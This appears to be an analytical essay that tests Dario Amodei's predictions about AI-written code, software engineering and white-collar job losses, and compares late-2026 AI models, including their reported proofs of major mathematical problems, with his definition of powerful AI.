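Executives kept making larger claims than the company did. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. In February, Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, recalled Amodei's 90% prediction and said that "today it's effectively 100%", according to *Claude writing Claude* (The Indian Express). That same month, Amodei told Patel that the 90% prediction had "happened at Anthropic".

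Anthropic later said, in a report covered by The Decoder, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its production codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic would be unlikely to say "more than 80%" if the share had already passed 90%. So unless the share fell during the spring, Amodei's statement to Patel was wrong for merged code, and Krieger's was even less accurate. Krieger may have been thinking of the product teams he worked with.

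In April 2026 Google, which has its own strong coding models and every reason to use them, put its share at 75%.

The latest figure, from Anthropic's share prospectus, is that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This is better evidence than a remark on stage, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Nor did Anthropic say how much of Claude's code reaches users without a person altering it. The company warned that no outside party had checked several of its operating figures. It also sells Claude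 Code, so a high figure helps promote its product.

### Which code?

Whether Amodei was right depends on what "the code" covers. He was answering a question about jobs in general and never mentioned Anthropic's codebase, so the phrase most naturally means the code that professional programmers write everywhere. Greenblatt called it charitable to apply the prediction to Anthropic alone.

The evidence on the wider readings of the prediction is poor. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) put the share of code written by AI at other software companies at 25% to 40%, without giving a source. In autumn 2025, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence,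 even though this one was unfavorable to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had marked the prediction in his calendar a year ahead, expecting to laugh at it. When the day came, he wrote in his post *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating at least 90% of all the lines of code written that day. He offered no data, but a high figure is believable because he was counting every line anybody produced, including hobby projects and programs that would not otherwise exist. Google's figure of 75%, from a month later, covers the company's own code, where AI's share is probably lower.

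The table measures each delay from the end of September 2025, the last date Amodei allowed.

| What counts as "the code" | Evidence | 90% by September 2025? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line anyone generates, anywhere | Gruber's guess that AI had probably passed 90% by March 2026 | Almost certainly false | Up to about six months, if Gruber is right |
| Code that companies in general put into use | Rough estimates of 20% to 40% in late 2025 and early 2026; 75% at Google in April 2026 | False | More than six months, with no evidence yet that it has happened |
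| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026; over 90% in September 2026 | False | About 8 to 12 months |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams by October 2025 | Roughly true | A month at most |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Possibly true | Probably short, but nobody has measured it |

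The third row is the fairest test possible with published figures. It assumes that Anthropic's "contributions" in September are comparable to the merged code it counted in May. On that assumption, AI reached the 90% mark between June and September 2026, 15 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had predicted three to six months. Greenblatt's estimate in October 2025 was 9 to 15 months, which was probably also a little too short.

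The other half of the prediction, "essentially all of the code" by March 2026, did not come true across Anthropic either, where the official share two months later was only a little over 80%. If "essentially all" means 99%, the September figure does not show that Anthropic had reached it, and the delay is at least six months. This should count much less against Amodei, because he had only said "may".

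Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against the prediction. He read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which would give roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Someone who had put 70% on failure would have given the actual outcome twice that probability, an advantage that forecasters call one bit. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have gained a little more than one bit, a modest advantage, similar to that from calling a single coin toss correctly.

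Two simple ways to apply this error to the powerful AI forecast give very different dates. Adding 8 to 12 months to the end of March 2027 gives a date between late 2027 and spring 2028. But Amodei's longest estimate for code was six months and it took 15 to 18, which is two and a half to three times as long. Multiplying the 24 months from March 2025 to March 2027 by the same factor gives 2030 or early 2031. One missed prediction isn't enough to tell which method is better, but it shows that Amodei can be right about a technology's direction and still expect it far too early, even when he is forecasting his own company only half a year ahead.

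### Why the share of lines is a poor measure of output

Patel raised this problem in February, pointing out that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already "write" all software in one sense. Amodei agreed, calling 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", and said people had misread him as predicting that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

Programmers also work out what to build, read other people's code, test and talk to colleagues. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that writing without using any of the engineer's time. The engineer saves 36% of the week and can do the same job about 1.6 times as fast. Greenblatt likewise guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. A commenter on his post found this hard to believe and expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that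 good companies don't merge bad code.

But merged code can be sound and still have little value. If an engineer goes on writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of minor tools and displays, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the engineer's work. Something like this happens at Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. According to *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」*, a Japanese account by かわさき (Kawasaki), 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was work they would otherwise not have done. Much of it was small repairs that had never been worth anyone's time. Such repairs have some value, but presumably less than the work the engineers would have done anyway.

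The prospectus's figures for code volume are even harder to interpret as a measure of productivity. In the three months to September 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder had reported eight times as much for the second quarter. If Anthropic measured both in the same way, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, but nobody claims that the company's useful work increased that much.

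The 45-fold increase is also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. In 2024 people wrote nearly all the code by hand. If each engineer now produced 45 times as much code and still wrote a tenth of it by hand, they would be typing about four and a half times as much as before, yet some engineers at the company say they no longer type code at all. Hand-written code per engineer would stay at its 2024 level only if AI wrote about 98% of the total. Either Claude's share by volume is well above 90%, or the two figures measure different things.

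Estimates of the actual speed-up are far smaller. Around September 2025, when AI was probably writing about half of the merged code, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, as Redwood Research noted. In the August survey, the self-reported gain was 50%. By October, Amodei was claiming that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Four months later, he told Patel that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% half a year earlier. A few teams may have produced ten times as much code while the company as a whole worked only slightly faster.

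Self-reports are also unreliable because developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, as METR found in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is out of date because the models in that trial were far weaker than today's. METR began a second experiment later in 2025. Among developers who had also taken part in the first, it estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. By then, many developers refused to do some of their tasks without AI, so the comparison probably left out the tasks where it helped most. The finding about self-deception is less dated because it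 concerns people rather than models.

Amodei responded to the first trial by saying that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. "There is zero time for bullshit," he told Patel, adding that the company sees its real productivity every few months in its new models. This is a fair argument that the tools help, but outsiders can't judge from it how much they help, and the developers in METR's trial were also sure that the tools sped them up, when in fact they didn't.

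Patel had also asked where all the new software was. He reasoned that if AI made programmers hugely more productive, there should be a "renaissance of software". The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang have since answered part of his question, in research that MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise in proportion to releases. A 30% increase in releases is large by the standards of most new tools, but most of the extra coding never became a finished product.

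### The Davos prediction about software engineers

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Amodei made a bolder prediction about software engineering as a whole. Rahul M (2026), in *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*, quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That range runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the first date has passed and the second is about seven weeks away.

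Several outlets turned this into a claim that software engineers could be obsolete within a year. Amodei separated the two ideas a few weeks later, when he laid out a series of stages for Patel:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of engineers' present tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
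4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The March 2025 prediction was about the first two stages, and the Davos prediction is about the next two. Even at the fourth stage, he said, engineers could find new, higher-level work managing the models, so the effect on jobs is a separate question.

He also gave Patel a slower timetable than he had given in Davos less than a month earlier. He expected models to be capable of "end-to-end coding" in "one or two years", or between February 2027 and February 2028. Even the start of that range is later than the latest date he gave in Davos. He may have been talking about "most" of the work in Davos and all of it in February, but it is equally possible that he doesn't hold either date very firmly.

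Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses how people and Claude divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. If execution is most of an engineer's job, then Claude was already doing "most" of it in these sessions. But "end to end" ought to include the planning, and people still made most of those decisions.

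Those sessions ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out. International Business Times UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code* reports that Claude's success rate inside Anthropic reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is very fast progress, although the figure means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. About one attempt in four still fails, and a person has to notice and fix it. Greenblatt's finding that AI can complete some programming jobs that would take people months also suggests fast progress, but only on jobs whose results a computer can easily check.

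In the autumn prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. By that description, the company has passed the first stage and may be close to the second, but this doesn't show that Claude completes 90% of engineers' tasks without them. The share of code that Claude writes can't show this either, because a person may have planned, corrected and tested all of it. Greenblatt's random sample of a company's own engineering tasks would be a better test, if someone counted how many needed a person only to request the work and accept the result. On the evidence so far, "all" looks very unlikely by 20 January, and "most" will depend on whether directing and reviewing count as part of the job.

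## Checking the prediction about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%. Employers are hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. The five-year window ends in 2030, and job losses would have to accelerate sharply before then for the prediction to come true.

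### The words and the window

Axios published the prediction on 28 May 2025. The reporters paraphrased its figures but quoted Amodei describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". One year later was 28 May 2026, and five years later is 28 May 2030.

In an interview broadcast on 16 November 2025 he again said one to five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He gave the same range in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", as quoted by Axios. Counted from then, the window runs from January 2027 to January 2031. Over eight months, the end of the window moved eight months later, and the date for powerful AI moved in a similar way.

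The May 2025 version is the better one to test. The January version uses the firmer "will" instead of "could", but it also replaces "wipe out" with the weaker "disrupt", and a disrupted job can survive with different tasks. The January version has no unemployment figure either.

### What should be visible by now?

Amodei never said how the losses would build up, so the table shows two possible paths to each of two deadlines. On the steady path, the same number of jobs disappear every month. On the other, total losses double every year. Both start with unemployment at 4% and end at 10%, the bottom of his range.

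| Deadline | Path | Entry-level office jobs lost by November 2026 | Unemployment in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | Steady | 25% | 7.0% |
| May 2028 | Doubling every year | 18% | 6.1% |
| May 2030 | Steady | 15% | 5.8% |
| May 2030 | Doubling every year | 4% | 4.5% |

The actual rate for November was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Only the bottom row is close, and half a point is small enough for ordinary ups and downs in the economy to hide. On that path, unemployment would be only 5.5% in May 2028 and would have to rise another four and a half points in the two years before the deadline.

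The unemployment rate can miss some of the damage because it counts only people who are looking for work, and the American workforce has shrunk through retirements and the government's immigration crackdown. The Straits Times describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market. But companies are not laying off office workers on anything like the scale Amodei described. New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person in October.

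### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence for the prediction comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a constant set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

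Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

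The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This fits the sequence in the original Axios article, in which companies first stop creating jobs and stop replacing people who leave. But most of the gap existed by the time Amodei made his prediction. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025 and widened by about four points in the next 11 months. At that pace it would reach roughly 36% by May 2030, which is large but short of the half in his prediction.

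Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Three of their own checks justify the caution:

- When they compared only the most and least exposed groups, young workers' employment had fallen by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed group. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to nine. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be best at exactly what universities teach.
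- Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Of the roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.
- A large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points, and statistically it could have been zero, against 13.2 points in the payroll data.

Even losing half of these jobs would not produce the unemployment Amodei predicted. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two groups most exposed to AI in 2022. If half of that 57% lost their jobs and none found another, less than 3% of all workers would become unemployed, raising the unemployment rate from 4% to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but unemployment of 10–20% would almost certainly require AI to remove many jobs above entry level too. The predictions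 about entry-level jobs and unemployment should therefore be judged separately.

### Is remote work the real cause?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have been too quick to blame AI. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, and remote work spread shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Beginners need more supervision than experienced colleagues, and supervision is harder remotely. Fortune (2026) reports a study of software engineers at a large American firm in which feedback on code increased by 18.3% when people worked in the office, and younger engineers benefited most.

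Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effect of AI exposure alone, a difference of two standard deviations, which separates an occupation well below average from one well above it, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The same difference in exposure to remote work, also estimated alone, predicted about the same fall. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

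The timing also supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. According to Temple University (2026), a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

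Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded that, in their own data, adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point estimate only to 15, and that the gap also appeared in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an AI effect. They suspect that the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles instead of payrolls.

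Remote work is more likely than AI to have started the decline, which began before ChatGPT existed. But AI better explains why the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than as an assistant. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, before the strongest models were released. AI probably accounts for part of the 19% gap, and possibly a growing part, but attributing the whole gap to AI would overstate the evidence for Amodei's prediction.

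### What Anthropic's economists found

Anthropic's researchers have been much less alarming than its chief executive. In a study from earlier in 2026, they used the government's monthly household survey to compare the unemployment rate of the quarter of workers whose tasks Claude covers most with that of the 30% whose tasks it hardly covers. They found no detectable difference in how the two rates had changed since ChatGPT's release.

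The method could detect a relative increase in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up what the researchers call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. They calculated that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs would raise national unemployment from 4% to 13%. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment would mean job losses of roughly that size.

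The study found that young people were starting new jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who didn't start new jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to college.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, contrasts this with Amodei's warnings. Both men can be right only if the upheaval comes after mid-2027. Unemployment would then have to rise by about six points in less than three years to reach even 10% by May 2030.

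In September, Anthropic's economists published *What will our economic future look like?*, which models the economy in 2030 under three scenarios. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, yet unemployment stays within its historical range. Unemployment rises above the level of a typical recession only in the extreme scenario, where it reaches about 12%. That scenario probably requires both AI that improves itself and rapid adoption. The economists gave no probabilities, and some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Still, in the company's own model, the unemployment Amodei predicted within one to five years appears only under the most extreme assumptions.

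### Capability and diffusion

Amodei distinguishes what AI can do from how fast organisations adopt it (economists call this adoption diffusion). In the January essay, he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, but allowed one to five years for the effect on jobs.

In a 2023 assessment, researchers judged that language models could in principle speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. Its economists attribute the gap to the models' limitations in some cases and, in others, to legal restrictions, the need for special software and the need for a person to check the work. The 33% understates total use of AI because it counts only Claude and gives half weight to tasks that Claude assists with rather than automates. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that nearly half of American workers use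 AI, but using a chatbot for some tasks is much less than handing over a whole job to it.

Because of this distinction, low unemployment would not disprove the forecast of powerful AI. A developer could finish training such a system in March 2027, and unemployment could still be 4% that summer because companies would not have had time to reorganise around it. McCrory's prediction for July 2027 is also compatible with this scenario.

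Slow adoption by companies would not excuse a failure of the jobs prediction. Amodei was predicting an effect on jobs, and his five-year period already includes time for companies to adopt AI. If they take longer, he will have been wrong about the speed of adoption, which was part of his prediction.

Amodei has since given another reason why jobs might survive. In May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient to use. For employment to hold steady in his example, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the work. If they bought only three times as much, 70% of the jobs would disappear. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the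 technology". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the pace of both capabilities and diffusion uncertain, and proposes policies for unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10% and at unprecedented levels. Planning for all three is sensible, but a forecast that allows for all three can't be tested against the unemployment rate.

We can test whether slow adoption explains the missing effects by looking at occupations where adoption is already deep. Claude covers 75% of the tasks of computer programmers, the highest share of any occupation. If AI could already do whole jobs, employment in heavily automated occupations should be falling at every age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the link between automation and lower employment was strong for workers aged 22 to 25, weaker for those in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Today's models seem to replace some of what beginners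 do, but not the judgement of experienced staff.

McCrory's explanation supports the same conclusion. He described AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning very uneven, and noted that there is no occupation on the government's list for which Claude handles every task. So part of the delay comes from the models rather than from cautious employers, and that part counts against the forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

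Unemployment near 4% in November 2026 would be much weaker evidence against the forecast of powerful AI than against the jobs prediction. Suppose unemployment that low had an 80% chance if powerful AI were about to arrive, because adoption takes years, and a 95% chance if it were not. It would then favour the sceptics by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Now suppose that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear by May 2030. Losses should usually have begun to show by now, so the chance of such low unemployment might be only 40%. If the chance is again 95% when the prediction is wrong, low unemployment favours the sceptics by about 2.4 to 1. With these invented but reasonable figures, someone who began at 50% on both claims would now be at about 46% on powerful AI and 30% on the jobs prediction.

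## Comparing the models of late 2026 with the definition

By early December 2026, AI could beyond reasonable doubt prove unsolved mathematical theorems, including some of the most famous, which is one of the examples in Amodei's definition. It had not met the definition as a whole. The evidence outside mathematics and programming is much thinner, and some of the strongest models still misunderstand requests that a smart employee would follow.

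Unreleased models count in this comparison as well as those on sale.

### The great proofs of 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues those problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had only found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and that Weil deleted the post.

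A year later the claims are much bigger and better supported. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is widely considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann proposed that the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on one line. If he was right, the count of primes differs as little as possible from the standard estimate.

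Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

- The statement of the hypothesis was the one already in Mathlib, which specialists had vetted.
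- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem he proved was identical to that statement, which rules out his having proved something easier by mistake.
- Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why Lean can check Claude's work without circularity. Lean's checker is a small, conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, whereas Claude is statistical, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions added.

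Few claims about AI have such good evidence, because nobody has to take Anthropic's word for the result. But no person has read the whole proof, and Alpöge has not released the written version, which he says is more than 250,000 pages long. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not evidence against the proof.

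OpenAI's proofs vary more in how well others have checked them. In September it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. The proof requires an outside force on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code and the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

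In October OpenAI said it had solved half of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had chosen, accepted the claim in November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remains unpublished.

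| Result | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean proof public; the Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" but is still reviewing it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's (OpenAI, October) | Human experts have worked through the argument |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem (OpenAI, October) | Lean proof public and accepted by five physicists; written proof withheld |
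| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Lean proof public and certified by several independent checks; written version unreleased |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI, November) | Nobody outside the team can fully check it until the authors release a file of numerical data |

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* details the last entry, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers the quasi-Riemann proof. The quasi-Riemann proof matters more than its fame suggests, because experts understand how it works and can judge whether its ideas are good.

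### How much of the work was Claude's?

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not who thought of it. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, said it seemed clear that Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints, Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Both accounts could be true if Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did most of the mathematics.

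An attempt from August is better evidence of what Claude can do without an expert guiding it. Anthropic set an unreleased version to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. But it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that did not work and left the vetting to 60 other copies of Claude. According to Scientific American, the people in charge did little more than tell it to keep going. The result impressed specialists, though it is a smaller achievement than the historic result Claude produced with a mathematician. It is still the closer match to the definition of powerful AI, because Claude worked almost alone and the definition describes a system that works by itself.

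### How often does AI succeed?

A model's success rate can't be calculated from a list of its successes alone. When OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results in the summer, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not say how many.

Epoch AI built a test called FrontierMath Erdős to measure how many open Erdős problems a model can solve. Bloom picked 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026, whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access, and must write a Lean proof or disproof that passes an automatic check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems,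 or 3%. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved five of the 68 problems (7%). This figure is not comparable with the 3%, because retries and larger budgets make the test easier.

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved at least once, and failed in all 172 attempts on the rest. So it solved a minority of the problems fairly reliably, and a few extra attempts at the others did not help.

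The definition compares AI with people, so the 3 per cent should be judged against what a person could do. No mathematician who had tried these problems had solved them, and a leading expert given three days on each would probably solve none. The test is also harder than ordinary mathematics, because a human author can cite an earlier theorem that may have to be proved from scratch in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in May, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

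By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 17 include work by anyone, with any budget, so they are not any model's score. Still, a quarter of these hard problems were solved in about two months, which suggests that the September scores went out of date quickly.

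### Science and writing

"Most relevant fields" is the hardest part of the intelligence requirement to judge. Even Brown, announcing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, claimed only that it surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains".

The broadest figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and notes that this is Anthropic's own number. No person knows enough subjects to do nearly as well unaided. But the exam's questions already have known answers, so the score doesn't measure the ability to make new discoveries, for which Nobel Prizes are awarded.

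In experimental science, that kind of evidence still comes largely from the companies. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it said the model had trained a scientific AI model with only high-level human guidance. Anthropic said this scientific model outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller, and promised to publish the details later. The result is impressive if it holds up, but training an AI model is close to programming, where Claude was already strong. A controlled laboratory trial would be far more convincing. For instance, independent scientists could run experiments proposed by a model and by leading researchers, without knowing who had proposed each one.

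The Yang–Mills proof is the closest of the proofs to a scientific result, and it illustrates how AI may be succeeding. OpenAI's model built on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished the programme by the 1990s. On his account, the field lacked skilled labour more than a new idea, and AI supplied the labour. Such labour is still a large part of what Amodei expects from a country of geniuses. But Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

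Amodei's examples also include writing an "extremely good" novel, but no tool can check a novel the way Lean checks a proof. A fair test would have experienced readers compare whole books by models and by admired novelists without knowing who wrote them. Short samples would be a poor substitute, because much of the difficulty is in keeping a plot and its characters coherent for 400 pages.

### Using a computer as a remote worker does

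Fable 5.2 accepts text and images and produces only text. Amodei's list also includes audio and video. His definition allows several models to work together, so a developer could reduce this gap by connecting a language model to others that handle audio and video.

Skill at using a computer matters more. OSWorld tests how well a model operates ordinary software on a virtual computer, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on version 2.1. On AutomationBench, another test in the same table, it scored only 51.4%, just behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. A reader who saw only one of these scores could think computer use was nearly solved or only half solved, depending on which one it was.

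Scores on such tests also depend on whether unfinished work earns credit. Suppose each task has ten steps, and a model always gets the first nine right and misses the last. It scores 90% if the test gives partial credit and 0% if only finished tasks count. Two models' results are therefore comparable only if both were scored the same way. For this definition, completed tasks are the right measure, because nearly finished work can still fail to achieve its purpose, as when an employee fills in a purchase order but never sends it.

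Amodei's definition requires a model to outdo the best people. Even a perfect score wouldn't show this without the scores of excellent human workers on the same tasks for comparison.

### Working alone for days

The two official Erdős solutions are strong evidence of autonomy. Astra worked on them for 15 and 16 hours without human help and produced proofs that passed the check. They easily count as tasks that take "weeks" if the definition means the time a person would need, but Astra took far less than that if it means the model's own working time.

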